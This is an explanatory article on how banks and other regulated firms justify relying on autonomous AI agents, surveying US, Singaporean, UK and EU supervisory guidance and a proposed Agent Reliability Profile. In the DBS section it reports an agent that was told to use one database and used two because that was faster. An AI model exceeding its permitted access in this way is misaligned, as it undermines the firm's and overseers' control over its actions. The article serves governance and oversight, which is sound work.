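# How Banks and Other Regulated Firms Justify Relying on Autonomous AI Agents

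## What it means for a regulated firm to rely on an AI agent

Banks, insurers and other financial firms have begun to give work to autonomous AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks and can change records, send messages or move money as they work. The firm remains accountable for whatever the agent does, so it needs a justification for relying on the agent that would satisfy both its board and its regulator.

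A regulated firm is a company that needs a public authority's permission to do business and must follow that authority's rules to keep it. A bank needs a licence to take deposits, for example, and an airline needs a certificate to fly passengers. The authority that examines the firm is its supervisor. For national banks in the US this is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and in Singapore it is the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS). Examiners ask for documents, question managers, check samples of files and tell the firm what to fix. If it doesn't, the supervisor can fine it, restrict its business or, as a last resort, take away its licence. Examiners rarely see an agent at work and rely mostly on the firm's evidence about it, so a bank that has no records showing that its agent works properly will do badly in an examination, even if the agent does work properly.

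Regulated firms have always delegated work. Banks, for example, hire call centres, rent computing power and buy software. They remain responsible for the delegated work because the duty comes with the licence, which the contractor does not hold. If a contractor mishandles a customer's money, the bank answers to the customer and the supervisor, and may then try to recover its loss from the contractor. *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) applies the same rule to agents, stating that handing a task to one does not pass accountability to the model's developer or the cloud provider. Accountability can hardly pass to the agent either, because it has no assets to pay damages with and no licence to lose.

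Opinion in the industry is less settled than that rule. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators. A plurality of regulators, 38%, put primary responsibility for AI on the regulated institution. Only 18% of financial firms and 16% of vendors agreed; both groups more often wanted to settle responsibility case by case. These are views about where responsibility ought to lie, and a bank that acted on the industry's view today would risk losing its licence.

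### An estimate, a draft and a payment

Suppose a company asks its bank to send $40,000 to a supplier it has used for years, but the supplier's account number changed yesterday. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have got into somebody's email.

In banking, a model is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate, such as a 7% chance that a payment is fraudulent. A clerk or a fixed rule then determines what happens to the payment. The bank can check the model by collecting a year of past payments with that score and seeing whether about 7% were fraudulent.

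An assistant might draft an email asking the customer to confirm the new account by telephone, or fill in the payment form. The clerk reads the draft and then sends it, changes it or throws it away.

An agent finishes the job. It looks up the supplier, finds the message announcing the new account, judges the explanation good enough, updates the record and releases the money. If it has judged wrongly, the bank's chance of getting the $40,000 back depends on the receiving bank and on how quickly the fraudster empties the account. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, grade actions by how far a firm can undo them. A draft for a person is fully reversible on their scale, and a note in an internal record is reversible. Moving funds is irreversible. (Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC. The paper is a working draft that proposes a standard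 way to describe agents, so its authors have an interest in the lack of a standard looking serious.)

Even when the fraud score is sound, the agent can go wrong at another step. It may open the file of a different supplier with a similar name, or treat an email from the fraudster as genuine. So the bank has to answer questions that did not arise with the model: which systems the agent can reach, what would stop it at $4 million if nothing stops it at $40,000, and who would notice a mistake. Banks have long experience in justifying models, but SR 26-2, the US banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on that practice, excludes agents.

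An AI system's risk depends as much on what it can set in motion as on how independently it works. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, an agent that works entirely unattended but can only read files is less risky, judged by its actions alone, than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The same product can also be harmless in one bank and dangerous in another, because it can do little with read-only access to a test system but a great deal with working credentials to the payment system. A vendor's certificate for the product therefore cannot replace the bank's own case about its installation.

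A firm relies on an AI agent when it lets the agent's output or action take effect without independently redoing the work. A bank relies completely on the payment agent. It also relies on the assistant to the extent that the clerk clicks "send" without checking the account number. A firm that redid all of the AI's work would not be relying on it and would have little reason to pay for it.

### What financial firms use agents for

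BNY, the American custody bank, is the usual example of large-scale use of AI agents. OpenAI (2025) reported in December that 20,000 BNY employees were building agents on Eliza, the bank's internal platform, which supported more than 125 live uses. OpenAI sells BNY the models and published the account as a customer story. BNY's *Technology & Innovation* page gives the same two figures but credits them to OpenAI, so it does not independently confirm them.

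The 20,000 figure also counts people who build agents, so it doesn't show how many agents the bank relies on. At first, employees could build agents only for themselves, and some can now share an agent with up to ten colleagues. Many of these tools presumably need about as much justification as a spreadsheet, but others need far more. One assistant cuts the legal review of a vendor contract from four hours to one, which would save about 9,000 hours a year across more than 3,000 contracts. OpenAI's account includes the hours but no error rate. BNY also runs what it calls "digital employees", which are agents with their own identities and access rights, and one of their jobs is to validate payment instructions. The trade publication CIO Dive reports that BNY has hundreds of them.

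DBS, the largest bank in Southeast Asia, has agents prepare the credit memos it uses to decide whether to lend to large companies. In Computer Weekly's *DBS holds off on letting AI agents run on their own*, the bank's data chief, Nimish Panchmatia, describes a chain of 70 to 80 agents that works through annual reports, news, internal notes and the client's finances. After a pilot with 150 staff, the bank is extending the system to about 1,500 relationship managers and credit risk managers, according to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*. The system produces a first draft, the relationship manager questions the system about its conclusions and asks for evidence, and a credit manager makes the final decision.

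Panchmatia stops there because, he says, the ability to build agents is improving at "5x" and the ability to control them at "1x". He chose these numbers for illustration and did not measure them. He gave a more useful example, in which an agent has access to two databases but is instructed to use only one for a particular task. It finds that using both is faster, and uses both. Panchmatia said this had happened elsewhere in the industry, though not at DBS. A bank executive has good reason to make the bank look advanced, so an admission that its controls are behind deserves some weight.

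The most often repeated industry-wide figure is that 62% of financial firms have deployed agents. It comes from a Cloud Security Alliance survey sponsored by Anjuna, which sells software for controlling agents and benefits from a finding that they are widespread and poorly monitored. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the respondents were 340 IT and security professionals, so the 62% is a share of people describing their employers. Of the rest, 27% reported no agents and 11% did not know. The Alliance says it defined agents broadly enough to include simple task bots.

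Among the organisations with agents, 63% used them in customer service, 41% in fraud detection and monitoring for money laundering, and 22% in credit underwriting and risk analysis. Press reports added that 93% of these firms gave their agents some autonomy, but most kept it limited. In 55% of the firms, agents did tasks under active human oversight, and another 33% let agents act alone in low-risk cases. Only 5%, or about 3% of all respondents, let them act independently on critical matters.

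Other surveys found different adoption rates. The Cambridge researchers found that 52% of financial firms were adopting agents, but more than half of those were still running pilots. Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is based on a survey by the central bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). About 100 firms completed it, and their answers were self-reported. According to 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times story, 80% of the surveyed firms had deployed agents, 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year.

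Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, an article for the trade publication Risk.net, advise taking such claims with "a pinch of salt", since nobody has a clear definition or a good way to measure the return. The UK numbers support both points. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, reported that 86% of firms in the same survey use AI of any kind. If 80% have agents, nearly every firm that uses AI has them, and it seems more likely that many firms are using the word "agent" loosely. In addition, 76% of large institutions told the Cambridge researchers that they found AI's value hard to measure. The totals of 52%, 62% and 80% probably do not measure the same thing, so they are weak evidence of adoption. The low figures for high autonomy seem more reliable, because two surveys with different samples and sponsors found 2%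 and roughly 3%.

Firms are responsible for the AI systems they use, even when outside suppliers provide them. In the UK survey, suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances about safety.

### Who answers inside the firm

A supervisor needs someone to question, so a bank has to assign its responsibilities to particular people. Banks usually split the control of risk among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. The business unit that takes a risk and earns money from it has to manage it day to day. Independent risk management sets limits, tests the unit's claims and can object. Internal audit checks whether both did what they were supposed to do and reports to the board.

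For the payment agent, the payments department would define the task, run the agent and monitor its results. Risk management would test the agent on its own cases, including ones that might expose the agent's weaknesses. Some months later, an auditor would sample released payments and look for proof that the controls were working on the days they were released. This separation is meant to keep people whose budget depends on the agent being approved from deciding whether it is good enough.

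This arrangement is harder to maintain when any employee can build an agent. DBS staff created 10,000 personal agents within months of getting the tools, its chief executive says in The Business Times' *CEO Tan Su Shan on how agentic AI is transforming the bank*. No risk department can examine that many one at a time. DBS keeps personal agents away from its production systems and puts agents that do touch production through its ordinary software controls. This is sensible, but it works only as long as the personal agents can't reach production.

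Each agent also needs a named person as its owner, accountable for what the agent may do and for the evidence that it does it properly. In the scheme that Hsu and colleagues propose, the owner has to sign off personally. If the bank's policy gives an agent read-only access but its credentials let it write to the database, the owner must either resolve the conflict or accept it under their own name. A committee can leave the same conflict unresolved for a year. The owner also needs the authority to switch the agent off, because without it their only role is to take the blame.

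### Four questions for an invented agent

In this invented example, a bank uses an AI agent to review 10,000 money-laundering alerts a month. Banks must by law watch for customers disguising the proceeds of crime, and their monitoring software raises an alert when a transaction looks odd. Most alerts have an innocent explanation. For each one, the agent reads the customer's file and payment history, then recommends closing the alert or escalating it to an investigator. It is wrong 1% of the time, or 100 times a month.

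If a person needed 20 minutes to work through an alert from scratch, redoing all 10,000 would take more than 3,300 hours a month, the work of about 21 full-time staff. The bank wants to save that labour, and it can do so only by relying on the agent. To justify that reliance, it has to answer four questions.

The bank's justification for relying on the agent depends on what the agent is allowed to do. For now, the agent only makes recommendations, which a person can ignore. Closing an alert is harder to undo, because the alert might never be looked at again. Filing a suspicious-activity report with the authorities is irreversible and has legal effect. The bank will need a new justification if it later lets the agent close alerts by itself, even if the software is the same.

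Even a 1% error rate doesn't show how well the agent does its job, because it doesn't show how the mistakes divide between false alarms and missed launderers. If the agent escalates an innocent customer, an investigator loses some time, but if it recommends closing the alert on a launderer, the laundering may continue for years.

A firm may know of faults in an AI agent it relies on. For example, the developer may have warned a bank that the agent misreads payment messages in certain languages. The bank may be able to keep using the agent, provided that someone has worked out what harm the fault could do, put a safeguard in place and accepted the remaining risk.

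When an AI agent fails, somebody has to notice and have the power to stop it. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, likewise wants banks to establish who can intervene, the limits of delegation, and the consequences of errors. For the alert agent, the hard part may come after the intervention, because 10,000 alerts will still arrive each month. The bank must then either find 21 people who still know how to review them or explain to its supervisor why the queue is growing.

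## What supervisors expect

Some of supervisors' expectations are more binding on banks than others. A bank must follow statutes and regulations, and can be fined for breaking them. Guidance describes what the supervisor regards as good practice, and a bank may do something else if it can defend the choice. A consultation paper or an official review contains proposals, which a bank can ignore until somebody adopts them. Almost everything supervisors have written specifically about AI agents is guidance or weaker. The law that binds a bank when it uses an agent is mostly older law about money laundering, lending and computer failures, which applies whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or an agent does the work.

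### The 2011 guidance in the United States

SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011, was for 15 years the main US text on how a bank should justify its models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had relied on models that underestimated how many of their investments could fail together. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, attributes part of the losses to a lack of independent challenge to those models.

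The agencies defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into a quantitative estimate. They said a model can do harm if it is wrong, or if it is sound but the bank uses it for a job it doesn't suit.

The agencies asked each bank to keep an inventory of its models, to document them well enough for an outsider to follow, and to have people with no stake in a model validate it. Validators were to examine the model's theory and data, check that it kept working as customers and markets changed, and compare its estimates with what then happened (outcomes analysis). If a model predicted credit-card defaults, for example, they would ask whether the bank could use data from a boom to predict defaults in a recession, and a year later they would compare the model's predictions with the actual defaults. The agencies also wanted banks to review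 every model at least once a year.

SR 11-7 was guidance, but banks treated it as something close to a rule and built departments around it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act's definition of a rule includes general statements of policy. An agency has to send such a statement to Congress, but this doesn't mean banks have to obey it. The American Banker article therefore reads too much into the finding when it takes it as a sign that the guidance carried full supervisory force.

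### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They kept most of the substance, including the model inventory, outcomes analysis and effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes. But they narrowed the range of banks and models to which the guidance fully applies.

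The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, and the great majority of US banks are smaller than that. A smaller bank may still find it relevant if it uses many complex models or has moved beyond ordinary community banking. SR 26-2 also narrows the definition of a model to "complex" methods, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it.

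How closely a bank should examine a model depends on the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much of the bank's business depends on the model's output, and the bank can often measure it, for instance by the size of a loan portfolio. Purpose is what the model is for, and assessing it takes judgement. The agencies generally regard a model as riskier if it helps a bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial risks. A forecast of how many tellers a branch needs on Fridays has low exposure and an unimportant purpose, so the bank may only have to list the model and watch for changes that would make it material. The bank should thoroughly validate a model that sets the interest rate on $20 billion of mortgages.

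The agencies have dropped the fixed timetable for reviewing models. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance blog that relays an analysis by the law firm Orrick, lists the annual review of every model among the dropped requirements, along with mandatory separation of reporting lines. The blog overstates the second change, because even in 2011 the agencies wanted people to judge independence by what validators did, and treated separate reporting lines as one way to support it. In SR 26-2 they say more bluntly that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the organisation chart.

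Bankers paid most attention to the statement in SR 26-2 that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". This changes less than it might seem, because the agencies' own regulations, which SR 26-2 cites, have barred examiners since 2021 from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act on violations of law and on "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore cannot fault a bank just for skipping a step that SR 26-2 describes, but can still object if the bank lent $2 billion based on an untested model.

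The OCC and the FDIC have also changed what they count as unsafe. The test they proposed in October 2025 focuses on practices likely to do material harm to a bank's finances. PYMNTS's *OCC and FDIC Set New Test for Unsafe Bank Practices* quotes the head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, who argued that "check-the-box compliance" can distract examiners and executives from material financial risks. According to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, the OCC may take enforcement action against a large or complex bank over practices that would not lead to the same action against a community bank.

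A financial test of this kind suits lending models better than agents. A bank could run a badly controlled customer-service agent for years without much danger to its solvency, and an examiner would struggle to call that unsafe. Money laundering is different because the law requires banks to report suspicious activity. A US bank normally has 30 days to do so after detecting it, and failing to report is a violation however small the effect on the balance sheet.

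### Footnote 3

In the third footnote of SR 26-2, the agencies describe generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude both from the guidance. The guidance still covers older kinds of AI, such as machine-learning models that score fraud risk.

The footnote also says that a bank's risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool, process or system the guidance excludes. A bank that reads the exclusion as permission to leave its agents ungoverned has therefore misread it. The American Banker article calls SR 26-2 "silent on what replaces the expectation", which isn't quite right, though the footnote gives banks only one sentence to go on. The mistake is easy to make because the OCC's announcement to national banks, *Model Risk Management* (2026), repeats the exclusion but omits the sentence about governing what the guidance excludes.

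Many agents would be out of scope even without the footnote, because they do not produce quantitative estimates. For example, an agent that recommends closing an alert gives the bank no number to compare with a later one.

SR 26-2 does not cover the hypothetical alert agent, even though the agent's recommendation may determine whether an investigator ever sees a customer's file. If the bank's monitoring software scores transactions with a complex statistical model, SR 26-2 covers that model, and its legal purpose counts towards higher materiality. Software that simply flags every cash deposit above $9,000 is not a model, so SR 26-2 does not cover it either. The OCC also withdrew a 2021 statement by several agencies on how model risk management relates to anti-money-laundering systems. The bank must still report suspicious activity, but it has lost some of the official advice on testing the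 systems it uses to do so.

In April the agencies also said they planned to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request collects opinions and creates no duties.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' AI, including agents. The title of the OCC's Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses a term the OCC adopted after an executive order that autumn. "Super Intelligence", or SI, covers everything that US law had called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". It therefore includes a machine-learning fraud score from 2015, and does not imply that a system can outthink people. The OCC discloses that it wrote the framework with the help of AI and that a person reviewed, edited and approved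 it.

The framework is an aid to examiners and sets no expectations for banks. Banks do not have to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Its wording is permissive, so a bank's controls "could increase" with the consequences of failure, and a bank "may" document what an agent is for. Banks still have good reason to read it, since it shows what examiners may ask about. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the law firm's clients much the same advice, though law firms earn money from clients who prepare.

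The OCC divides the subject into sixteen components and groups them under six pillars. Cybersecurity and human controls each belong to two pillars. Human controls require a person either to approve an action beforehand or to watch the agent and be able to intervene. The questions in the right-hand column apply the pillars to the invented alert agent and do not come from the OCC.

| Pillar | Components | A question about the alert agent |
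|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Can the agent close an alert, or only recommend closing it? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What follows if it recommends closing the alert on a launderer? |
| Control | Human controls; cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; data governance; model risk management | What prevents it from opening files it doesn't need? |
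| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who owns it, and which figures does that person see? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Who reviews the alerts on the day the bank switches it off? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What evidence is there that the controls worked last March? |

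A bank may classify each of its uses of AI by the consequences of failure, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", roughly how much of the deciding and acting the bank has handed over. The classification does not depend on technical sophistication, so in the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's list of factors a bank could weigh includes effects on customers, the sensitivity of the data, the breadth of the agent's permissions and reversibility, which Hsu and colleagues also stress.

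Classifying by consequence also fixes a weakness in the way many firms sort their technology. A bank that sends only its most advanced AI to the risk department would examine the drafting tool for months but barely check the simple agent that can access the payment system.

The OCC's material on monitoring covers both average performance and what Morrison Foerster calls "low-frequency events that could cause material harm". If 99 of the invented agent's 100 monthly mistakes each waste an investigator's afternoon and the other closes the alert on a trafficking ring, its accuracy is 99%. Its accuracy would be the same if all 100 mistakes were minor, so a monitoring report that gave only the average would not show the difference.

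The OCC regards some of the validation principles for ordinary models as instructive for agents, but allows a bank to adapt how often, how widely and how independently it checks an agent. It allows this because an agent can respond differently to the same input on different days, and because an outside developer may keep changing the underlying model while the bank uses it. A bank may also plan for other people's agents, such as a customer's agent that logs in to make payments.

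In some respects the OCC has deliberately asked for less. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and a bank need not define a separate AI risk appetite, meaning how much risk its board is willing to take. If an agent makes bad loans, the loss is counted as a credit loss. This avoids a duplicate bureaucracy for AI, but a fault shared by agents in lending, payments and customer service may show up as three small problems in three departments. The OCC says the framework may help banks trace AI's effects across risk categories, but it does not require banks to measure the combined effect.

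The OCC examines national banks and federal savings associations. State-chartered banks are supervised at the federal level by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, and the framework does not apply to those agencies' examiners.

### Singapore

MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026, and they cover every financial institution and every form of AI. They therefore apply to a Singapore bank's agent whether or not the agent counts as a model.

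Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) summarises four expectations. Firms should oversee AI risks with clear accountability, manage those risks from an AI system's design to its retirement, control the risks of AI from outside suppliers, and do all of this in proportion to the risk. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* that the board and senior management also have to set a clear risk appetite. The OCC has told US banks that they don't need a separate risk appetite for AI.

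CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that MAS holds a firm accountable for the AI in the services it delivers, including AI that someone else developed or operates. This standard would be difficult for the many UK firms that told the Bank of England they relied mainly on suppliers' assurances.

The Guidelines are not yet in effect. Firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* describes the 2027 part as oversight and risk management systems, and the 2028 part as controls over the AI life cycle and the firm's capabilities. The order makes sense because a firm needs to know which AI it has before it can test it. It also means a bank can let an agent act today and have two years to meet MAS's expectations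 on testing it.

The earlier consultation draft gives more detail on how firms would classify their AI. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, firms would keep an up-to-date inventory and assess how much each use matters. MAS proposed to base that assessment on the AI's impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. The OCC plays down technical sophistication, so a complex system with harmless permissions could be rated riskier in Singapore than in the US, though reliance and impact would usually bring the two ratings closer. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, also about the draft, lists human oversight and testing among the life-cycle controls.

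MAS guidelines are not legally binding, but how closely a firm follows them can affect MAS's assessment of the firm's risk. They therefore carry more weight with a bank than the OCC's framework, which sets no standard for the bank to meet.

The industry mostly liked the approach. ASIFMA (2026), the trade association for Asian securities firms, strongly supported MAS's aims in its response to the consultation. MAS also reported strong support for principles applied in proportion to risk, which leave the details to firms.

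MAS may issue further guidance on agents. Tan reports that it will consult the industry in 2027 on what guidance would be useful. MAS had already proposed a framework of safeguards for agents, known as SAFR, in July 2026. In *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong* (Gan, 2026), the MAS chairman announced a national programme on safe transactions by agents. None of these steps yet imposes new requirements on firms.

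### The United Kingdom

The UK's counterpart to SR 26-2 is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. It took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and the steps a bank takes when a model performs badly.

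SS1/23 can cover an agent that SR 26-2 leaves out. The PRA's definition of a model also begins with a quantitative method, but the output may be qualitative. A language model is a statistical method that produces text from text, so a recommendation to close an alert could count as a model's output. The PRA also names AI as one of the reasons for its principles. A bank might argue that the agent as a whole, with its tools and permissions, is more than a model, but it would struggle to argue that no model is involved.

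A supervisory statement sets out what the PRA expects but is not a rule. The senior managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, is binding. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The regulator can fine or ban a manager if the bank breaks a regulatory requirement in that manager's area and the regulator shows that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. In SS1/23, the PRA links its expectations to this regime by asking the bank to give one senior manager overall responsibility for model risk management.

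Under this regime, the responsible manager must personally justify relying on an agent. If the alert agent missed a series of launderers, the manager would have to explain what steps they had taken beforehand, and "the supplier told us it was accurate" would be a weak answer. The regime doesn't specify which steps are reasonable for an AI agent, so a manager who approves one in 2026 may learn whether their steps were reasonable only after a failure, from people judging with hindsight.

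The FCA, which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, has so far applied its existing rules to AI rather than writing separate ones. In January 2026 it asked Sheldon Mills, one of its senior officials, to examine how AI could change retail financial services in the longer term, including through agents that act for consumers. The Mills Review of July 2026 is advice to the FCA, and its recommendations do not bind firms unless the FCA adopts them. New rules would normally require a consultation first.

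### The European Union

The EU is the only one of these jurisdictions with a general AI statute that binds banks. Its AI Act puts the heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. In finance, these are assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The credit category explicitly excludes fraud detection. The high-risk duties would probably not apply to the invented alert agent, since money-laundering checks by banks are not on the list. Nor would they apply to an agent like the one at DBS that prepares memos on loans to companies, because the credit category covers only loans to individuals.

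The law requires human oversight of high-risk systems and specifies what it involves. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust an answer because a machine gave it. The bank using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank that builds its own system takes on the developer's duties as well. A firm that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

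The Act's oversight duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, partly because the technical standards were late. Until then, a European bank can run a consumer-credit agent without having to meet these duties.

The General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that machines make alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Because the court looked at how much the lender relied on the score, a bank cannot avoid the restriction by having an employee formally approve each decision if the employee nearly always follows the score.

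The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers computer systems in general, including agents because they are software. A firm's management is ultimately responsible for technology risk. The firm must keep a record of its systems, test them, report major incidents and include specified terms in its contracts with suppliers. EU authorities directly oversee the suppliers they designate as critical, which include the largest cloud companies.

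DORA deals well with an agent that crashes, leaks data or is hacked, but it is less help when an agent runs without a technical fault and exercises bad judgement. An incident under DORA involves some compromise of the firm's system security, so a wrong recommendation alone would probably not count.

The main documents differ in force, date and reach:

| Document | Force | Date | Reach over AI agents |
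|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US) | Guidance | In effect since 17 April 2026 | Excludes them, but expects the bank's own governance to cover them |
| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 (US) | Aid to examiners, no expectations for banks | Issued 4 November 2026 | Covers them |
| MAS Guidelines (Singapore) | Guidance | 7 October 2027, with some parts by 7 October 2028 | Cover all AI; consultation on agents planned for 2027 |
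| SS1/23 (UK) | Supervisory expectations | In effect since 17 May 2024 | Can cover the models inside them |
| Senior managers regime (UK) | Binding | In effect for banks since 2016 | Covers them like any other activity |
| Mills Review (UK) | Recommendations | July 2026 | None unless the FCA acts |
| AI Act, high-risk duties (EU) | Binding | From 2 December 2027 for credit and insurance uses | Only in listed uses |
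| DORA (EU) | Binding | In effect since 17 January 2025 | Covers them as computer systems |

### Whether banks need new rules

Some people think supervisors already have the principles they need. The headline of Harker (2026), *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, states this view. Harker is a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. IBM argues in a white paper that AI agents in finance need no new system of governance, only a more explicit, continuous and disciplined use of model risk management within the three lines of defence. IBM sells AI to banks, so it would gain if they could approve it under existing procedures.

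The argument still has merit. A bank needs an inventory, a named owner, independent testing and a plan for failure whether it relies on a regression or an agent. Rules about a particular technology also become outdated. A rule from early 2024 would have been about chatbots, and banks would now be arguing over whether it covered software that can move money. The OCC was concerned enough about this to call its framework a "living document" and promise regular updates.

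The American Banker article criticizing SR 26-2 accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful projects. But it objects that the agencies removed a framework that did not fit without replacing it, while examiners will keep asking how a bank tests and challenges its agents.

The article argues that agents also differ in kind from the models SR 11-7 governed. Several agents may work in a chain, each using the previous one's output, so a mistake can spread before anyone sees it. This is a real difficulty, and a current one, as the chain of 70 to 80 agents at DBS shows. But the article exaggerates the novelty, since supervisors ask banks in both SR 11-7 and SR 26-2 to consider the combined risk of models that depend on each other. The article also cites a finding by the AI company Galileo that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions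 within four hours. That figure comes from a vendor and concerns an agent under somebody else's control, so it is poor evidence about how ordinary mistakes spread.

The article's point about insurance has had less attention and may matter more. Since January 2026, standard policy wording has allowed insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability cover, and AI suppliers' contracts often cap the supplier's liability at 12 months of fees. A bank that pays a supplier $500,000 a year and loses $5 million through that supplier's agent might recover a tenth of the loss. The bank therefore has reason to want good evidence before it relies on an agent, whatever its supervisor requires. The gap in cover is a weaker reason for new rules, since a firm that bears its own losses already has an incentive to be careful. The case for rules is stronger where customers or victims of crime bear the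 loss.

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators' "wait and see" approach to AI. It asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and how much assurance senior managers should have before letting their firms use it.

The committee's request about assurance addresses the main point in dispute. Existing principles list what a bank should consider but rarely specify how much evidence is enough, and agents make this harder to work out. A bank could validate a credit model in January and expect it to be the same in June, but the alert agent's developer may have replaced the underlying model twice by then. A bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, but it may never learn that a closed alert involved a money launderer. Model risk management also offers little guidance on what an agent should be allowed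 to access or change, because credit models have no permissions to limit.

A single error limit for all agents would not solve this, because the tolerable error rate depends on the harm the errors do. But supervisors could give more guidance without setting a number, for example by stating what kinds of tests they would accept or which changes to an agent should trigger a new validation. Until they do, one examiner can accept the alert agent's 100 monthly mistakes and another can reject them at a different bank, without either contradicting SR 26-2 or the OCC's framework.

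## How a firm sets the limits of an agent's authority

An AI agent is reliable only for a particular use. If the bank in the invented example let its alert agent close alerts or freeze customers' accounts, the agent's error rate would still be 1%, but its mistakes would do far more harm. The bank therefore can't decide from the error rate alone whether to rely on the agent. It first has to set the agent's operating boundary, the stated limits within which the bank claims the agent is reliable.

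The fullest published method for writing down such a boundary is the Agent Reliability Profile, which Hsu and colleagues circulated as a draft in September 2026. MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, backs the draft. Hsu used to run the OCC, so the draft presumably reflects what an examiner would want documented. It is still a proposal awaiting field trials. The first planned trial would test only whether two firms describe the same agent in the same words. The plan allows for dropping Profiles if they then turn out to cost too much or to inform no decisions.

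### The five parts of a boundary

Hsu and colleagues write the scope of a claim about an agent as:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

D is a deployment, meaning one agent as one firm has installed it, with a particular model version, set of tools, credentials and owner. T is the autonomy tier, which grades how much the agent does without a person. O is the operating setting, A⁺ is the set of permitted actions, A⁻ is the set of prohibited actions, and C is the controls around the agent. The firm claims that, as long as the controls C are in place, the agent works reliably at tier T in setting O and takes only actions in A⁺ and none in A⁻.

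The claim covers only that combination. If the bank moves the agent from retail to corporate customers, O changes, and the bank has no claim until it retests the agent.

The notation requires the firm to make claims that a test could show to be false, unlike "our agents operate under robust governance". The claim about O is false if the agent carries on after a case has left the setting O describes. The claim about permitted actions is false if the agent's credentials allow something outside A⁺, and the claim about C is false if the manual describes a control that nobody switched on. An examiner can check credentials and controls against the live system without waiting for an accident.

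The Profile does not specify how wide a firm should make the boundary. A bank that let an agent release any payment up to $10 million could fill in the Profile faultlessly, as long as the agent stayed within that limit. The board and the supervisor still have to judge whether the limit is sensible.

### Who takes over when the agent cannot continue

Engineers grade automated cars partly by who has to drive when the system gives up. Hsu and colleagues adapt that idea into five tiers.

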